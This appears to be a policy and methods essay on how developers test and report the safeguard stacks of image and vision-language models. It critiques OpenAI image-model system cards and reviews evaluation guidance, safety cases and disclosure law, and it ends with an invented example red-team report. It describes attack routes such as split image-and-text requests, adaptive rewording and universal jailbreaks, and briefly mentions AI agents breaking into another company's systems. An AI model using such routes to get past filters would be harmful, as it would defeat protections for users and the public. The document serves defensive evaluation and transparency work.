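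A likely reason is that one check examines the text request and the other examines the resulting image. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 for cyber misuse seems to have gained much less from a second check, but both the prompts and the answers were text. Two products from one company are not enough to establish a rule, and their tests were quite different. Still, the Images 2.0 figures are the best evidence from a commercial product that a text check and an image check can each catch what the other misses.

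The low correlations were measured on prepared prompts, though. An attacker who kept adjusting a request could look for innocent wording that still produces a subtly harmful image. Such requests might be rare in OpenAI's set but common among a determined attacker's attempts, and the two checks would then fail together much more often.

The table also shows how an early layer can make later ones look worse. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so it produced harmful images less than a third as often as instant mode. But each check caught a smaller share of the harmful images in thinking mode, probably because the model had already dealt with the most obvious cases. Together, the filters missed three times as large a share of harmful images in thinking mode as in instant mode. The overall results were still nearly the same, with harmful images getting past every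 layer in 0.87% of instant generations and 0.84% of thinking ones.

### What the 99% leaves out

In OpenAI's main result for instant mode, 99.1% of the prompts led to a safe outcome. Of these outcomes, 2,427 were images that didn't break the policies even without filtering, and the filters accounted for the other 658. OpenAI deserves credit for also reporting that 22% of the images would have been harmful without the filters, because that figure serves as a control.

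The card reports no false refusal rate alongside the 99.1%. OpenAI could have measured part of it in the same test by counting how many of the 2,427 acceptable images the image check flagged. A proper measurement would also need ordinary harmless prompts.

The safe outcomes also depend on the grader. OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements on each image, which doesn't remove consistent errors. The card doesn't name the grader or say how closely it is related to the monitor. If the two are similar models, they may miss the same images, and the test would count those as safe. Suppose the grader missed one harmful image in ten, so the true number of harmful images in instant mode was 761, not 685. If the filters also missed all 76 extra images, the share of harmful images that got through would be 3.3%, nearly four times the reported 0.87%.

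OpenAI also published only the success rate per image, although it had the data to work out the rate per prompt. The first run in thinking mode produced very few harmful images, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again and pooled the results. The 58 images that got past both checks could have come from 58 different prompts or from fewer prompts that succeeded more than once. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once, in an average of about two tries each, could therefore be as high as 1.9%.

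For anyone interested in VLMs, the most important omission is a separate score for the monitor's check on uploaded images. The table gives results for the checks on the prompt and the finished image. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images that fell under the biology policy. It reports that the monitor's recall (the share of harmful images it catches) and precision (the share of flagged images that are harmful) are "comparable" to those of its text-based systems, but gives neither figure.

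### Images 2.5 and results by subject

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, from September 2026, drops the separate results for the two checks. It gives results by policy area instead, for two new models named Sunburst and Flare. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures for Sunburst. The last is the share of unsafe results that the filters missed, calculated as

missed share = unsafe images shown / (unsafe images blocked + unsafe images shown)

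| Policy area | Safe image made | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
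| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

The stack protects users differently depending on the type of content. For sexual content, the image generator rarely produced anything safe, so nearly all the protection came from blocking, which worked very well. For wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent crime, most prompts led to a safe image, but the filters missed more than a fifth of the rest. The 2.86% rate of unsafe images shown understates this weakness because the filters had so little to catch. The filters may have missed an even larger share, since some blocked prompts might have led to safe images if allowed through.

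OpenAI ran significance tests, which the Images 2.0 card doesn't include. It used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and considers only the prompts where their outcomes differ. If the systems were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Even if every difference favours the same system, it takes at least six to reach the usual 5% threshold.

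None of the changes in the share of unsafe images shown reached that threshold. The overall fall from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09% for Sunburst could therefore be due to chance. The card does not give the number of prompts, but its percentages for extremism are exactly what a set of 39 prompts would produce. If the set is that size, the apparent improvement from 2.56% to 0% is a difference of one image.

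The same product also scores differently in the two cards. In April, OpenAI reported that harmful images got through in 0.87% of cases for the instant mode of Images 2.0 and 0.84% for the thinking mode. In September, it gave 1.64% for Images 2.0 as the baseline for the new models. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from changes in the prompts, the grader or the filters. Sunburst's 1.09% in the September card suggests an improvement over that card's baseline, but comparing it with the 0.87% in the April card would suggest that the defences had got worse.

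As OpenAI stresses, the 1.09% also does not estimate how often ordinary use leads to harm, because the company wrote the prompts to be difficult. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with the company's products. Estimating how many harmful ones reach users would also require knowing how common such prompts are. If one in 10,000 prompts were as bad as those in the test, and 1% of them got through, about 4,000 harmful images would reach users every week. OpenAI does not publish the actual share of such prompts in either card.

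### Images sent to a chat model

OpenAI uses a different test for models that read images and answer in text. The vision section of its Astra card describes the test as a set of forbidden requests that combine text and images, scored by the share of responses classified as safe. Astra generally scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

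The test comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), and OpenAI also used it for GPT-5.2. Reusing the test makes models easier to compare, provided that the requests and the grader stay the same. But the test was 14 months old when OpenAI applied it to Astra. By then, the company had introduced harder text tests and dropped two prompt-injection tests because newer models were doing too well on the existing ones.

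In one text test of Astra, OpenAI also uses automated attackers that hold a conversation with the model and change their approach after each answer. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts, so the score shows how protection weakens as the attacker keeps trying. The vision section has no comparable test.

The vision section also doesn't specify which safeguards were active. OpenAI ran both Astra's general harmful-request tests and its jailbreak tests without the surrounding safeguards. If it ran the image test the same way, that test measured only refusal training. The card compares safety with helpfulness on legitimate requests for the model in general, but the vision section doesn't do this for images. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a better score on harmful images came with more refusals of harmless ones.

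These results can quickly go out of date. In November, less than three months after Astra's release, OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, after which OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this unfavourable result, which also shows that Astra's scores can't be assumed to hold for its successor. Such an adjustment can affect harmless requests too, so OpenAI would have to measure refusals of both high-risk and harmless requests again, with and without images.

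### How the disclosures compare

The table sets out what each card, or in Astra's case its vision section, reveals about the tests with images.

| Card | Safeguards tested | Attacks and budget | Grading | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (2023) | Refusal training; the model and its refusal system together | Prepared requests, number not in the text; 25 outside experts, hours not given | Share of requests refused | Not in the text |
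| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Prompt check and image check, separately and together | 3,112 prepared prompts, with repeats in thinking mode | Automated, by consensus of ten judgements | None |
| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Whole stack only | Prepared prompts, number not given | Automated | None |
| Astra's vision section (September 2026) | Not stated | Prepared requests from a test introduced in 2025 | Share of responses classified as safe | None |

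Developers' published evaluations include almost no attackers who adapt. The outside experts who tested GPT-4V could change their approach as they went, but OpenAI published no success rate for them. All the published percentages come from prepared requests. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI acknowledges that its findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts and the specific models and safeguards it tested. The retests by Nasr and colleagues suggest how much difference an adaptive attacker could make.

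Later reports aren't always more detailed. OpenAI published results for each layer of Images 2.0 but not by subject, while for Images 2.5 it published results by subject but not for each layer. An evaluator would need both to find out, for example, whether the defences miss images of wrongdoing because the prompt check is weak, the image check is weak, or the two share a blind spot. OpenAI also gave the number of images in its biology test for Images 2.0 but not for Images 2.5.

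In November 2026, OpenAI published a separate card for a single layer, an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (OpenAI, 2026). The card covers offline tests, performance on live traffic, trials with partners and known limitations. A card like this helps other companies decide whether to use the classifier, but it can't show how much the classifier would add to their existing layers.

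The GPT-4V, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 cards give no reasons for what they leave out. Developers have good reason to keep some details private. Published prompts would help attackers, and other developers could train on them, which also worries MLCommons. A precise list of the subjects on which a filter is weakest could also help attackers, although OpenAI published results by policy area for Images 2.5. Neither concern applies to the number of prompts in a test or the false refusal rate on harmless images, which would help an attacker very little.

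## What a red-team report should contain

Developers' cards leave out different things partly because there is no agreed format for reporting safeguard tests. Published guidance covers much of what a format would need, but it is scattered and mostly concerns AI systems in general rather than layered defences that handle images.

### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute divides the evaluation of safeguards into five steps, each of which could become a section of a report:

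1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A rule that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, some keep people from getting access at all, and some keep the others working over time.
3. Collect evidence. It can come from red teaming the whole stack or its parts, from fixed sets of test prompts or from automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of it or check what the developer has gathered.
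4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. Outsiders should be able to criticise this justification, and the institute sees value in publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary.

In a VLM stack, the filters, the probe and refusal training belong to the first group in step 2, and account checks belong to the second. The third group includes fixing known weaknesses and paying outsiders to report new ones. It is easy to forget because requests don't pass through it.

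The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the paper these steps are based on, includes a "lightweight" template. The template lists questions for developers to answer as they carry out an assessment, and is meant to make reports from different companies easier to compare.

The steps leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Replaying a fixed set of prompts counts as evidence in step 3, so a developer could complete all five steps without testing against an attacker who adapts. Given the retests by Nasr and colleagues, results from fixed prompts shouldn't be the main support for any claim about security.

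### From hours of attack to a decision

Step 5 also requires some idea of how much protection is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses which measurements developers should use and what threshold they should apply when deciding whether to release a model. One possible approach is to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

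*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the developer's AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold T. The safety case considers attackers who are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

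Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Each red teamer tries to get the model to answer all of them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give), and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.

The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when the system would have banned them and adds time to their totals for each one. A second team measures how much delay a ban actually causes.

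The next step is to turn hours into risk:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk if the assistant didn't exist. The safeguards change only p(t):

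p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where r is the number of requests answered, Q is how many a novice would make per day with no safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. In this model, safeguards reduce risk by making attempts take so long that people give up.

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and each needs 300 answers. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 30 days, half of the people making the attempts persist that long, and a tenth of those succeed, so the model predicts one success a year. If the safeguards add 60 days and only one person in ten persists for all 90, it predicts 0.2 successes a year. If 0.1 successes a year would happen without any assistant, the safeguards cut the assistant's contribution from 0.9 to 0.1 successes a year.

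The formula also shows why the time to a first jailbreak is not enough. One stack might take 40 hours to break with a universal jailbreak, after which further requests take no extra time. A second might give a harmful answer after an hour, but take another hour for every new request. For 300 requests, an attacker would need 40 hours on the first stack and 300 on the second. A report that gave only the time to the first success would wrongly rank the first stack as stronger against this attacker.

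The imaginary developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T, keeps testing after release, and acts within a month if the risk is on course to exceed T. In a simulation of a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so acting within a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is much weaker if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

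They also call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Nobody knows how many people will try or how long they will persist, so the final figure is based mostly on expert opinion. Measuring the effect of bans in a separate test and then adding it to the calculation has the same weakness as calculating a stack's strength from its layers, because fear of a ban can change how an attacker searches. The method is still useful because it requires the developer to say in advance which result would stop a release. For a VLM, the requests would also need versions with images, or the curve would describe only text-only attacks.

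### Settings and instructions

Readers can't judge a result without knowing how the developer obtained it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a common record for AI evaluations, based on 52 papers and 12 interviews. The record covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. Software collects published results and shows readers whether they could repeat a test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the score and whether that score is comparable with others.

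A study of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models found that 96.5% of cases lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length or the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choice is). For 98.2% of the pairings of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Some settings may be in documents that the study's software doesn't collect, so developers' actual reporting could be a little better than these figures.

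To repeat an attack on a stack, a reader would need the version and threshold of every filter as well as the basic settings. The cards also give each score a path from a family of benchmarks down to a particular subset and scoring rule. A red-team report could usefully include a similar path from the overall attack success rate down to the route, the attack method and the number of requests.

The report should also include the instructions that red teamers received. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) and found 13 ways in which the exercises differed, including how precisely the instructions named a risk, whether they gave examples, how much time testers had and what rewards testers could earn.

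The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. One automated attacker followed all 45 versions against five open models, producing 20,812 usable results. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions included definitions of harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often with medium-length instructions than with either short or long ones.

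The kind of harm the attacker was instructed to look for mattered nearly as much as the model it attacked. A typical change of target model shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by 1.24. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these shifts would raise it to about 21% and 20%, respectively.

Part of this effect comes from the harm itself, since naming a different harm changes what the attacker asks for, and models resist some kinds of harm better than others. The remaining differences between the five original texts shifted the odds by a smaller factor of 1.16. The comparison also covered only three kinds of harm and five models, and used no human testers. Still, the result is a good reason to publish the instructions, or at least describe them. If nobody told the testers to look for a type of harm, their failure to find it is weak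 evidence that the stack prevents it.

### What the law requires

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the Act's rules became enforceable in August 2026 for new models and will become enforceable a year later for older ones.

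Signatories to the Code of Practice submit a safety report before releasing a model with systemic risk, and they also publish a summary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists safeguards and outside evaluations among the report's contents. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers must bring in independent evaluators unless the model has already been shown to be comparably safe or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get access to internal activations and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They could then compare the defended model with an undefended one, which most outside tests have not been able to do.

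*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Most of the harms in image benchmarks, such as hateful memes or encouragement of self-harm, fall outside that definition.

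The law doesn't require developers to report attack success rates, search budgets or false refusal rates. They must list the kinds of output a model supports but not the kinds of input, so the entry for a VLM that answers only in text could omit images entirely. The law also doesn't require annual outside audits, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, though a 2026 Illinois law does.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but this requirement is only as strict as the frameworks themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them.

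### What to publish and what to share privately

Openness lets other people check a developer's claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency isn't enough without independent verification. It cites a report on AI policy in California, which describes how tobacco companies misled the public about the evidence on smoking. Published detail has already exposed mistakes in AI research. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues could object to a comparison between an attack that used one try and another that used 392 because they could find out how many tries each had used.

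But detail also helps attackers. Anyone can reuse a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and variations may keep working after that.

The sensible compromise is to publish the methods and totals and share working attacks privately. Feffer and colleagues similarly described their attack method and success rates publicly but withheld the collection of attacks and answers, which they offer on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected companies.

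When deciding whether to publish a detail, a developer can weigh how much it would change a reader's judgement against how much work it would save an attacker. The number of attempts can completely change how readers interpret a success rate, but it barely helps an attacker. A working prompt is very useful to an attacker and adds little for readers who already know how often it worked. Success rates for each image route are harder to decide on because they help both readers and attackers. The developer could repair the weakest route before publishing its exact rate, and until then share the figure only with regulators and outside assessors.

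Secrecy about the basic design is harder to justify. Testers should assume that attackers already know the design, so listing the layers in order should reveal little that the stack depends on keeping secret. Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years.

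Developers can make repairs public without revealing the attack. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each fixed safety flaw an identification number, as the software industry does for security flaws, so that customers can see whether their version includes a particular repair.

### Who controls the text

When the attacks stay private, the public has to trust someone who has seen them. An outside assessor is more credible than the developer, provided the developer can't rewrite the assessor's conclusions.

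In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They write mainly about companies' internal use of AI, but their terms for publication would also suit tests of customer products. The developer would get a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions, which could cover sensitive information but not merely embarrassing findings. The assessors would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

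Existing arrangements have been looser. In July and August 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. They published a detailed report, but OpenAI had the right to remove any nonpublic information except for an agreed description of the work. A wider METR report on four companies omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

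Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but if they used it mainly after bad results, the published assessments would make the industry look safer than it is. An exit clause would therefore defeat the purpose of a safeguard test that supports a public claim.

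### A model report

The VLM assistant in the example below, Halyard, and all figures are invented. The last column shows whether each field comes from published guidance or from the experiments and tests of stacks.

| Field | Entry (invented) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Stop people without specialist training from getting detailed help with serious physical harm | Guidance |
| Limits set before the test | Upper 95% limits below 10% for attack success on every route and for false refusals on sensitive subjects | Guidance for having a threshold; evidence for including false refusals |
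| Stack, in order | Version 3.2: account check; text filter, which also reads words found in pictures; image filter; system prompt; model with refusal training; probe; output filter, which reads text only | Guidance for the list; evidence for the order and version |
| Routes | Typed; words in a picture; request split between a picture and a sentence; several turns with pictures | Evidence |
| Attacker's access | Knows the design but sees only the final reply | Guidance |
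| Search budget | 200 harmful requests per route; two automated methods with 50 tries each; 12 people with 40 hours each | Both |
| Instructions | 300 words with two examples and no definition of harm; full text shared with the assessor | Guidance |
| Grader error | In 500 randomly chosen answers, the grader caught 41 of 50 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 9 of 450 others | Evidence |
| Outside check | Assessor saw every attack and published a separate statement; two redactions, neither affecting its conclusions | Guidance |
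| Not tested | Account checks, small pixel changes, video, languages other than English, conversations over ten turns | Both |

False alarms add up over repeated tries, so human reviewers confirmed at least one harmful answer for every reported success. For each remaining request, they read the most suspicious unflagged answer.

The next table shows the share of the 200 requests on which either automated method succeeded. The attackers repeated their search for every row with the same budget.

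| Defence (all figures invented) | Typed | Words in picture | Split request | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 62% | 71% | 66% | 74% |
| Model and text filter | 31% | 38% | 64% | 55% |
| Model and image filter | 62% | 52% | 63% | 70% |
| Model and system prompt | 58% | 67% | 64% | 71% |
| Model and probe | 24% | 29% | 35% | 33% |
| Model and output filter | 18% | 19% | 27% | 24% |
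| Full stack | 3% | 4.5% | 11% | 6.5% |

A report should include a bare-model row because some layers mostly block attacks that would have failed against the model alone. The separate rows show that the text and image filters barely help against split requests. When the developer removed the output filter from the full stack, the success rate of split requests rose from 11% to 28%. Removing the image filter raised it only to 11.5%.

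Automated attacks on the full stack succeeded in 160 of 80,000 attempts (0.2%). Seven of the 12 human testers got at least one harmful answer, and the median time to the first across all 12 was 29 hours. The most general jailbreak they found worked on 9 of 50 requests not used in the search for it. The public report includes these totals, but the jailbreak goes only to the developer and the assessor.

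Two routes failed to meet the 10% limit, so the developer gave the output filter access to the picture and retrained the probe. When the testers replayed the old attacks, only one of the 50 combinations of request and route that had succeeded still worked. The developer then commissioned a new search with the full budget. The table shows the results, with the upper 95% limits in brackets.

| Test of the full stack (all figures invented) | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3, new search |
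|---|---|---|
| Attack success, typed | 3% (6.4%) | 2.5% (5.7%) |
| Attack success, words in picture | 4.5% (8.3%) | 3.5% (7.0%) |
| Attack success, split request | 11% (16.1%) | 6% (10.2%) |
| Attack success, several turns | 6.5% (10.8%) | 5% (9.0%) |
| False refusals, 10,000 ordinary requests | 0.4% (0.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |
| False refusals, 1,000 on sensitive subjects | 6.1% (7.8%) | 7.4% (9.2%) |
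| False refusals, 500 in the same visual format as the attacks | 9% (11.8%) | 12% (15.1%) |

The repairs nearly halved the success rate of split requests but made the product somewhat worse for harmless users, especially those who send pictures that resemble the attacks.

Version 3.3 still narrowly misses its limit because the upper bound for split requests is 10.2%. The developer releases the typed version, keeps picture uploads off for the public, and plans a new test with 400 fresh requests. If the success rate stays at 6%, the larger sample will lower the upper bound to 8.8% and uploads can begin. The report also schedules the next full test for three months after release and requires an earlier one if the developer changes the model or any layer.
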